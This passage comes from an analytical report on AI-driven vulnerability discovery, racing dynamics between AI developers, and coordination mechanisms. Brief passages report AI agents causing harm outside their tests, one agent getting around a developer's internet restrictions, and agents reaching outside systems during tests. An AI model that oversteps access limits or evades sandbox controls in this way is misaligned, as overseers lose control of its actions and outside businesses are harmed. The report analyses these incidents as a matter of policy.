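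By autumn, Stenberg's problem was the volume of reports. In the week before 24 October, curl received about ten new reports a day from all sources, and he spent most of the week sorting them (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). He also had to update his own website that week because of the PHP flaws. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) described every key maintainer as strained and overloaded. Since 26 October, the project has therefore taken reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity.

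This change ends secrecy for the least serious flaws, which seems sensible. However, attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix exists, and they sometimes combine several into one serious attack. Coordinated disclosure depends on maintainers having time to handle private reports, and here they no longer had enough.

Anthropic also added to the load on maintainers. In November, VulnCheck examined 34 reports that Anthropic's open-source scanner had produced for curl. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged the other nine. Anthropic hadn't reviewed these reports by hand, so they don't contradict the 94.2%, but they do suggest that its unreviewed reports are less reliable.

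Other AI searches have helped curl a great deal. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Stenberg brought a release forward by a few weeks because someone had reported a high-severity flaw, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (DIGIT, 2026) reports that Stenberg credited Anthropic with a significant vulnerability fixed that month, probably the same flaw.

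That release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. AISLE, a small security company that combines AI with human reviewers, reported 18 of them. In its press release, AISLE (2026) says that curl accepted 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August, and quotes Stenberg praising their accuracy and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. This is not a neutral source, but Stenberg had asked the company for a full review of his code, which he would not have done if its reports had wasted his time.

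### Paid staff and volunteers

Staffing seems to explain the different results. Microsoft and Cisco, which have security engineers to repair flaws, kept up, while volunteers without such staff fell behind. The Linux distributions Mosk followed also fit this explanation, since they have dedicated security teams and mostly kept pace without Mythos.

But part of the difference comes from which flaws each source can count. Mosk can count a flaw only after somebody discloses it, and firms usually wait until they have a fix, so a firm with a thousand unrepaired flaws on a private list would look as fast as one with none. Anthropic counts every report it sends, including those nobody has dealt with.

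There are signs that the large firms have lists of flaws they have not yet made public. Anthropic announced in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Mosk estimates that the 13 firms together disclosed about 470 more flaws a month than they would have without early access. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take them almost two years. Some of the 10,000 may belong to other partners or turn out to be less serious, but Mosk agrees that fixing may already be the bottleneck for flaws not yet public. Anthropic also reported in May that Palo Alto Networks had put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, which suggests that the firms are at least fixing more flaws than before.

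The quality of the reports also matters. The same curl team handled AISLE's findings and the scanner's within a few months. It accepted nearly all of AISLE's and rejected more than half of the scanner's, spending hours on them that it could have spent on repairs. The comparison isn't exact, since AISLE's "valid" findings include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. KIberblick has had a similar experience with its own small AI search, checking each flaw before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

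So staffing probably explains only some of the conflict. The large firms could help settle this by publishing how many AI-found flaws they have confirmed and how many remain unfixed.

Until then, Anthropic's spending seems weighted too heavily towards searching, because the programme is short of people to make repairs. The credits, which mainly pay for searching, are worth up to 25 times as much as the donations. However, they cost Anthropic less than their face value, and partners can also use them to write patches.

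### How long the head start lasts

One way to estimate the length of the defender's window is to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. According to Mosk, when the UK's AI Security Institute looked at cyber tasks in July 2026, it found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed like American models released four to seven months earlier.

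If Mythos Preview follows that pattern, attackers could expect an open-weight equivalent between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Members that joined later have a shorter window:

| Defender | Access from | Days if the lag is four months | Days if it is seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partner | 7 April | 122 | 214 |
| Organisation added in June | 2 June | 66 | 158 |
| Project using the open-source scanner | 8 October | 0 | 30 |

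Some launch partners had been using the model for several weeks before April, so their window is a little longer.

Before the launch, the Glasswing firms had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days, and a typical fix took about 110 days. A launch partner that found a flaw on its first day and fixed it in 110 days would leave customers 12 days to install the patch if the lag is four months, or about 100 if it is seven. An organisation that joined in June would still be working on the fix when a four-month lag ended. Firms can move faster in an emergency, but few could work at that speed on every finding.

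Open-source projects are in a worse position. As far as Anthropic knew, about seven in eight of the findings it had reported to them were unpatched even at the end of the longer window. Some of those were false alarms or only weeks old.

The window could be longer than the usual lag because Mythos was an unusually large advance. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on CAISI's test of exploit writing, less than half of Mythos Preview's score, though it came out only ten weeks after Glasswing began. The window could also be shorter, because attackers might not need an open-weight model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Glasswing began. In an academic test with 898 real vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 wrote working exploits for 120, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. The public version of GPT-5.5 restricts such work, so how much it shortens the window depends on how well its safeguards work.

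Attackers are already building AI into their work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group found an exposed server in November with a system that attackers had built to research and exploit vulnerabilities. This means they will be able to use a better model as soon as they get one, though it doesn't show that they already have one as good as Mythos.

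Anthropic no longer assumes that a flaw stays secret for long. From January 2027 it will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, because a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Google's Project Zero is moving from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Once both companies reach 30 days, they will be asking for repairs on a schedule that the Glasswing firms did not meet, since those firms completed about a quarter of theirs in three times as long. Anthropic promises to send a patch or a workaround where it can, and to agree longer timetables for software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure. Unreviewed findings from its open-source scanner are exempt.

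Each more capable model gives defenders a new head start. If maintainers are still working through the last model's findings when the next one arrives, the new findings will lengthen their backlog before they improve anyone's security. Hackaday describes how OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for flaws in October and, by its own account, found 2,300 possible flaws in about ten days, 948 of which led to working exploits. During those ten days, other people patched more than 100 flaws of the same kind and were publicly discussing about 300 more. OpenAI says it is working with the kernel's developers and starting with the most critical flaws.

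### Who is left out

Organisations outside a trusted-access programme can still benefit from it. A village clinic that runs Windows receives the same patches as JPMorganChase, whoever found the flaws. The clinic loses out if its software comes from a company without access, if it relies on a custom-built system, or if nobody there installs the updates. Poorer organisations are more likely to have each of these problems. The cost of searching for flaws is also an obstacle. OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel used about $1.2 million of computing at OpenAI's list prices, which is affordable for a large software company but not for a hospital.

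Independent researchers have the skills to use such models, and those who pass vetting can now use some less restricted ones. But vetting tends to favour people with an employer and a public record, while projects such as curl rely partly on volunteers who report flaws under a nickname.

The security case for excluding whole countries is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic has an obvious reason not to give a powerful hacking tool to companies that the Chinese or Russian government might pressure. But the rule, which Mosk compares to an export control set by a private firm, leaves Chinese manufacturers with weaker tools for finding flaws in their own products, many of which are in homes in other countries. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, accounted for 906 of the vulnerabilities in Mosk's Chinese sample, and attackers use flaws in such devices to hijack them and build networks that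 can attack anyone. Anthropic could reduce this risk without giving Chinese firms the model by scanning their products itself and sending them the results. The firms would still have to trust Anthropic, and Chinese law would require them to report each flaw to their government within two days.

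## What goes wrong when developers do not coordinate

An early-access programme gives defenders a head start only until another developer releases a similar model. When developers act separately, they may cut back on safety to win a race, or leave others to pay for shared protection. One developer may release something dangerous because it misjudged the risk, or alarm a rival by protecting itself.

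### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

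Suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, the probability that its own AI works. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*. The second team therefore does better by undercutting the leader if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader can choose safety of at most Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

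If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance. If the leader with the small lead raised its safety level to 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.5, which would give it a higher expected payoff than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader would like to be more careful, but the second team would then overtake it.

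The gap in capability between the top two teams usually shrinks as the number of teams grows. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas for teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
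| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would help it. The risk can be higher when teams also know their rivals' capabilities than when each knows only its own. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, two bitter rivals face a 42% risk when all capabilities are public and 33% when each knows only its own.

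The model gives some support to a division of labour. A cautious developer that moves to the frontier adds a team to the race, whereas an organisation that only finds and blocks attacks does not. With enmity of 1 and all information public, adding a third team raises the risk from 67% to 75%. Supporters of safety-focused developers would object that all teams in the model are equally willing to cut safety, while their case rests on some companies being more careful than others.

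### What rivals know and how they respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. A state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 73% when it is 10. A state gains little by cutting safety if luck mostly decides the winner, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

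Luck also changes the effect of information. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, while two states that learn they are close may cut safety further. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. They illustrate both effects with Cold War cases, which were chosen for that purpose and so don't test the model. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. By contrast, the United States sped up its satellite programme after the launch of Sputnik correctly showed that its rival was slightly ahead. Frontier AI looks more like the Sputnik case, because the leading companies are only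 months apart and publish test scores that show it.

In both models the teams choose their level of safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm therefore has a selfish reason to avoid a disaster, even one its rival causes.

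The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while a firm is above the threshold. It also depends on how much a firm's own progress raises its profits (α) and how much its rival's progress lowers them (β). Take the simplest version, in which the hazard is constant above the threshold. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever no longer makes sense for them. In between, either outcome can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3, faster safety progress changes the result completely:

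| Safety progress (*g*) | Safe pace fails below | Endless racing fails above | Result at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Safe pace |

Faster safety progress could make restraint profitable for the companies doing capability work, which is a better argument for defensive work than the claim that it reduces harm. But the progress has to be on the danger in question. Patching web servers, for example, doesn't help anyone align a model. And if the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows with the distance above it, endless racing can remain possible no matter how fast safety improves.

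In the middle case, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This difference of only 1.5% is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race.

Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain. If companies keep new models internal for some time before release, a firm that exceeds that pace can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain a safe pace only if this delay is short. Openness helps in their model because firms can respond to what they see, whereas it could be harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*. Frontier development has so far been a continuing contest, which favours openness. That could change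 if companies came to believe that the next model would settle the race.

### How much of the risk comes from the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. In its scenario, three companies advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the share of computing power that all three devote to capability research lengthens the time to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4.1%.

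Gan also tests adding safety research without slowing the race. If every company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 53.6%, so more defenders may not make up for an unrestrained race. Restraint by one company also achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

These figures mostly reflect Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as does the target he used to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. He then chose the strength of competition that would make companies race at the assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition produces that speed. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and it is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a catastrophe.

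More surprisingly, Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. Accelerationists could cite this result in favour of open source, but they might not want the slower pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and Gan points out that foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

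### An experiment with human players

The formal models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by having 338 participants play rival companies in pairs online. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. That risk was proportional to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

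Both of the experiment's main preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and people who were cautious in a separate gambling task did not play more safely.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found most clearly that players responded to their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. The effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. In the game, players bore the risk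 of their own unsafe choices. A company that could pass much of that risk to the public would have less reason to be careful.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models, which chose more extreme strategies than people did. Simulations with AI players are therefore a poor substitute for human participants.

### Leaving protection to others

Suppose four developers depend on the same free software library. Any of them can spend $4 million finding and fixing its flaws, and each such effort saves every developer $2 million in expected losses.

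| How many pay | Net gain to each that pays | Net gain to each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | $0 |
| One | −$2 million | $2 million |
| Three | $2 million | $6 million |
| All four | $4 million | n/a |

A developer is $2 million better off if it doesn't pay, whatever the others do. So nobody pays, and each developer misses out on the $4 million it would have gained if all had paid. The loss to society is larger, because many other organisations use the library too. This helps explain why volunteers with too little time maintain software that rich companies need.

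Rivalry makes the problem worse, because a company that protects its competitors also helps them compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed their model so that the loser's precautions mattered as well as the winner's. Each state then kept less of the benefit of its own safety work. Safety falls to 55% of its earlier level when both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own capability. They compare this to pollution. Since 1985, governments have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides, because a country keeps more of the benefit of cutting its own sulphur.

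Frontier developers do pay for some shared defence, so the example with four developers is too bleak in one respect. Anthropic gave money to groups that secure open-source software, and Microsoft funded the body that controls access to its biosecurity data. A company may pay because it wants goodwill or customers for its security products. It may also be large enough to save more than $4 million by itself, in which case it should pay even if nobody else does. These incentives would probably lead companies to protect their own products and the shared software they use most, and to give less attention to code that matters mainly to small organisations. The results of Project Glasswing roughly fit this pattern, although differences in staffing and record-keeping could also produce it.

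How much harm a lack of coordination does depends on the kind of defence. A software flaw has to be found only once, so one company that shares its findings can help everyone a great deal, though it can't install the patch on everyone else's machines. Screening orders for dangerous DNA depends even more on coordination, because a customer refused by a careful manufacturer can try a careless one.

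A division of labour doesn't solve this problem by itself. Even if the four developers agreed that a specialist should protect the library, each would still prefer that the other three pay the specialist.

### One careless release

Even without a race, careful developers are subject to the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but judge an action independently. If any one of them can take the action alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. If ten developers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

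One of the ten can wrongly choose release even if none of them is greedy or biased towards it. In the paper, each person estimates the value of an action with a random error that is equally likely to be too low or too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits into the Australian countryside, but it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, to decide that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They became one of the country's worst pests.

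Teams that find attacks face the same problem when they decide whether to publish. If 20 teams know about an unpatched flaw and each has a 5% chance of revealing it too soon, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Dividing the search among more organisations may uncover more flaws, but it also increases the number of people who could reveal one too soon.

A single developer can also block an action that requires all of them. If a voluntary pause works only when all ten developers join, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has about a 40% chance of failing.

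The 40% figure assumes that the developers make independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same outside test, and the test wrongly cleared a dangerous system 5% of the time, the chance of a release would fall to 5%, though all ten might then release it together. The 40% figure also assumes that ten developers have the dangerous system at the same time. Usually one or two have it first, so the risk starts lower and grows as others catch up, and later developers can learn from how the first ones behaved.

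A more basic objection is that people who defy their peers have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most other officials with access presumably thought he should not. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a little more of it helped. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on the original objection.

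The unilateralist's curse matters most for AI when a release is irreversible. Developers therefore have much more reason to defer to others' doubts before publishing an open-weight model than before offering one as an online service.

### When protection looks like a threat

Missile defence is the standard example of a security dilemma. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the victim's. The threat of retaliation with the remaining 100 deters the attack. Now suppose one country builds interceptors that can stop 100 warheads. They would be almost useless against an attack with 1,000, but they could stop the whole retaliation. The other country may therefore see the interceptors as preparation for a first strike, and build more warheads to overcome them.

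The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, which they reduced to one site in 1974. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from smaller hostile states. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and described them as a response to the US withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the treaty shows that both governments once thought it worth leaving most of their territory undefended to avoid alarming each other.

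*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a similar fear about AI in a formula, where a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any gain for one state therefore makes the other less secure, whatever the first state's intentions. A state that pauses to improve safety falls behind and becomes less secure, so the paper concludes that states will race with as little safety as possible. But the formula leaves out the harm an AI disaster would do to both states, because the paper treats that danger as more distant than defeat by a rival. When Fudenberg and Koh include a shared disaster in their model, firms can sometimes sustain a safe pace.

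Unequal access to AI resembles missile defence in that a rival may see a defensive measure as a threat. The model that helps American companies repair their software could also find flaws in Chinese software. The Chinese government can't check whether Anthropic's partners keep to defensive work, or whether American agencies have similar tools. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to give any country a reliable first strike or a perfect shield against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not test such a complicated plan, and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering weapons. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail might still attack.

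The repairs are much less threatening than the model. A missile shield protects only the country that builds it, while a patch for Windows also protects Chinese hospitals that use Windows. China also does not need American hospitals to stay vulnerable the way a nuclear power needs its missiles to get through. Its intelligence agencies may lose some secret ways into American networks, but they should expect that anyway, because software makers fix flaws all the time. The missile shield analogy therefore fits the restricted model better than the patches it produces, and it would fit the model even better if governments used it to prepare attacks.

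It fits competing companies poorly. OpenAI has little reason to fear that Anthropic will attack it. If Anthropic's products become more secure, OpenAI may lose customers, but that is ordinary competition.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is some evidence for the racing models' predictions about how companies behave. The company dropped its pause pledge and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

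A policy of this kind could prevent a pause that everyone wanted. If two evenly matched developers both adopted it, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would pause, even if each would have paused had the other done so. Making restraint conditional on a rival's behavior can help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can sustain a safe pace because each will keep to it only while the other does. The February policy instead makes a pause conditional on how far behind the rival is.

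Later in the year, both companies paused some of their work on their own after AI agents caused harm outside their tests. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks in August it paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools.

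These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the racing model, in which a company that slows down always loses and therefore never does. They are weaker evidence against the other versions. The August pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work, a delay that a company can absorb when the leading developers are months apart. The incidents also harmed the companies themselves, because a developer whose agents break into another business may face lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. A company that pauses to avoid such harm to itself might still accept risks that would fall mainly on the public. And because both companies had incidents within a few months, each could reasonably expect the other to slow down too.

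Anthropic gave up more when it postponed its next model by at least six weeks, but critics thought it was already ahead. If they were right, the delay fits the racing model too, since a leader can give up some of its lead for safety. A long pause would be harder to explain if the company were level with its rivals or behind them and they carried on. OpenAI's September pause comes closest to this, because the company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

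## How rival developers can coordinate

A company that pauses by itself has to guess what its competitors will do. Competitors can instead promise each other what they will do, but they often have good reasons to break their promises. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, describes five conditions that make cooperation more likely. It helps if companies trust each other, gain a lot by cooperating, and all suffer when nobody cooperates. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by taking advantage of a rival that cooperates.

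Suppose two developers can each warn the other about attacks on their models. If both do, each gains 4 units, and if neither does, neither gains anything. If only one does, it loses 2 because it has shown a rival its weak points, and the silent rival gains 3. If *p* is the chance that the rival sends warnings, a developer gains 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average by warning the rival and 3*p* by staying silent. Warning the rival is better only if *p* is above two thirds.

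| What changes | How likely the rival must be to share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| Mutual sharing brings each company 5 instead of 4 | 50% |
| An unanswered warning costs 0.5 instead of 2 | 33% |
| A silent company gains 2 instead of 3 from its rival's warnings | 50% |
| Mutual silence costs each company 1 | 50% |

These figures are invented, but they suggest why it matters what companies leave out of a warning. If companies remove customers' names and details of the model, they lose less when a rival doesn't share in return, so they can share with a rival they hardly trust. But if a silent company gained 5 from its rival's warnings, it would always do better by staying silent, however much it trusted the rival. A penalty of 2 for silence would make sharing better whenever the rival had any chance of sharing too.

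### Sharing threats and reporting flaws

Sharing information about threats requires less of a company than any other form of coordination. If a developer closes the account of someone who was using its model to plan attacks, that person can open an account with a competitor the same day. A warning lets the competitor watch for the same behaviour, and it doesn't reveal how either model works.

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, by the American law firm Akin Gump, lists safety research, best practices and information-sharing among its aims. The four companies and three others had just made voluntary commitments to the White House. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) reports that these commitments included sharing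 information about risks and vulnerabilities, and that Nvidia, IBM and six more companies joined them that September. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Members exchange these reports in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how many attacks the reports have prevented. A member that stays silent mainly risks losing the goodwill of the companies whose warnings it wants. That risk may be enough to make members share routine warnings, but it gives them little reason to admit something embarrassing.

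Coordinated disclosure is more demanding, because the finder has to keep quiet about a discovery that could bring it attention. Rivals need to share very little to do it, though. In October 2026, Wiz, which Google owns, and Calif, which uses OpenAI's models, found flaws in PHP. The volunteers who did much of the patching needed an accurate report and time to act on it, but they did not need either company's model. No law made the finders wait. Security researchers follow the practice because their reputation depends on it, and software makers cooperate partly because most finders set a date after which they will publish anyway.

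A case in cryptography went further, because the people who received the report gave up their own design. The US standards agency NIST had been running a competition for new digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that its Mythos model had improved the best known attack on HAWK in 60 hours, effectively halving its key strength. Halving a 128-bit strength would reduce the attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

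According to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, in the small newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and agreed on the publication date with them. The designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public. They could move quickly because they had had weeks to check the mathematics, and because HAWK was only a candidate, so nobody had to replace it in working systems.

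### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other run their own safety tests on models they had already released. Each company accessed the other's models through the standard API, with some external safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. Anthropic had no commercial reason to report this, which makes the finding more credible. It also found that two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

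The exercise could not delay a launch, because the models were already public, and neither company could examine the other's internal calculations. The companies also remained commercial rivals. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests. Separating safety tests from general access is probably right, but it leaves each company to decide which of its competitor's requests count as safety work.

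By September 2026 the cooperation had become more regular. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. The report's source was Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who compared the partnerships to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

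The comparison fits one of Askell and colleagues' conditions very well, because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline and a serious AI accident could frighten customers away from every developer. But airlines also face independent accident investigators who can demand evidence, and these partnerships have no equivalent. Kitson gives no details of what the three companies exchange or what a company would lose by leaving, so there is little basis yet for judging what they have achieved.

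### Evaluators, auditors and government promises

Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators, who are outsiders, the kind of access employees have. These evaluators would do part of the investigator's job before an accident. They see far more than a competitor could, because a company can show them an unreleased model without helping a rival copy it.

The companies can still decide how much access to give, and Mowshowitz found that they had given less than they promised. An evaluator who objects can complain inside the company, publish what the contract allows, or resign. Evaluators who spend years alongside a company's staff may also come to see problems the way the staff do. It would help if somebody other than the company paid the evaluators and chose their replacements.

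The White House Accord, which six American companies signed in September 2026, adds auditors and boards of directors. NDTV Profit reported at the time that nobody could enforce it in court. The administration met the signatories again on 3 December and announced dates for some of the promises, as CNA (2026) reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
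| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models don't access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls on unexpected access address a real problem, since agents at more than one developer had reached outside systems during tests. The accord's dates also make broken promises easier to notice. But each company hires its own auditor, and does so a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Each company also sets its own standards, so two companies could comply while following different rules. The commitment on the board committee is weaker still, because the companies agreed only to "aim to" have it meet. As of early December, the accord had produced a schedule.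 The first real test will be whether the auditors publish findings unfavorable to the companies.

A text that the French government announced on 9 November 2026 includes more countries. Libnanews (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and preparing ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list the results that aren't sensitive.

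The directory is the most useful of these ideas, because it would let a small country or a hospital learn from tests it could never run itself. But the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. That flexibility makes the text easier to sign, but it also makes the results harder to compare. Britain wants to continue the work when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

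### The encryption warnings of late 2026

Within days of each other, Anthropic published a result about encryption, the American government warned about discoveries it did not describe, and rumours spread that were probably false. Many people thought these were all one event.

The main replacements for the encryption that a quantum computer could break rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. In a common version, a computer hides a secret in a long list of equations and adds a small random error to each one. The equations would be easy to solve without the errors, but nobody knows a fast way to solve them with the errors.

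NIST's two main standards of this kind are ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which they use for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose equations are built from repeating algebraic patterns that keep the keys short. Unstructured lattices lack these patterns, so they are less efficient but may give an attacker less to exploit.

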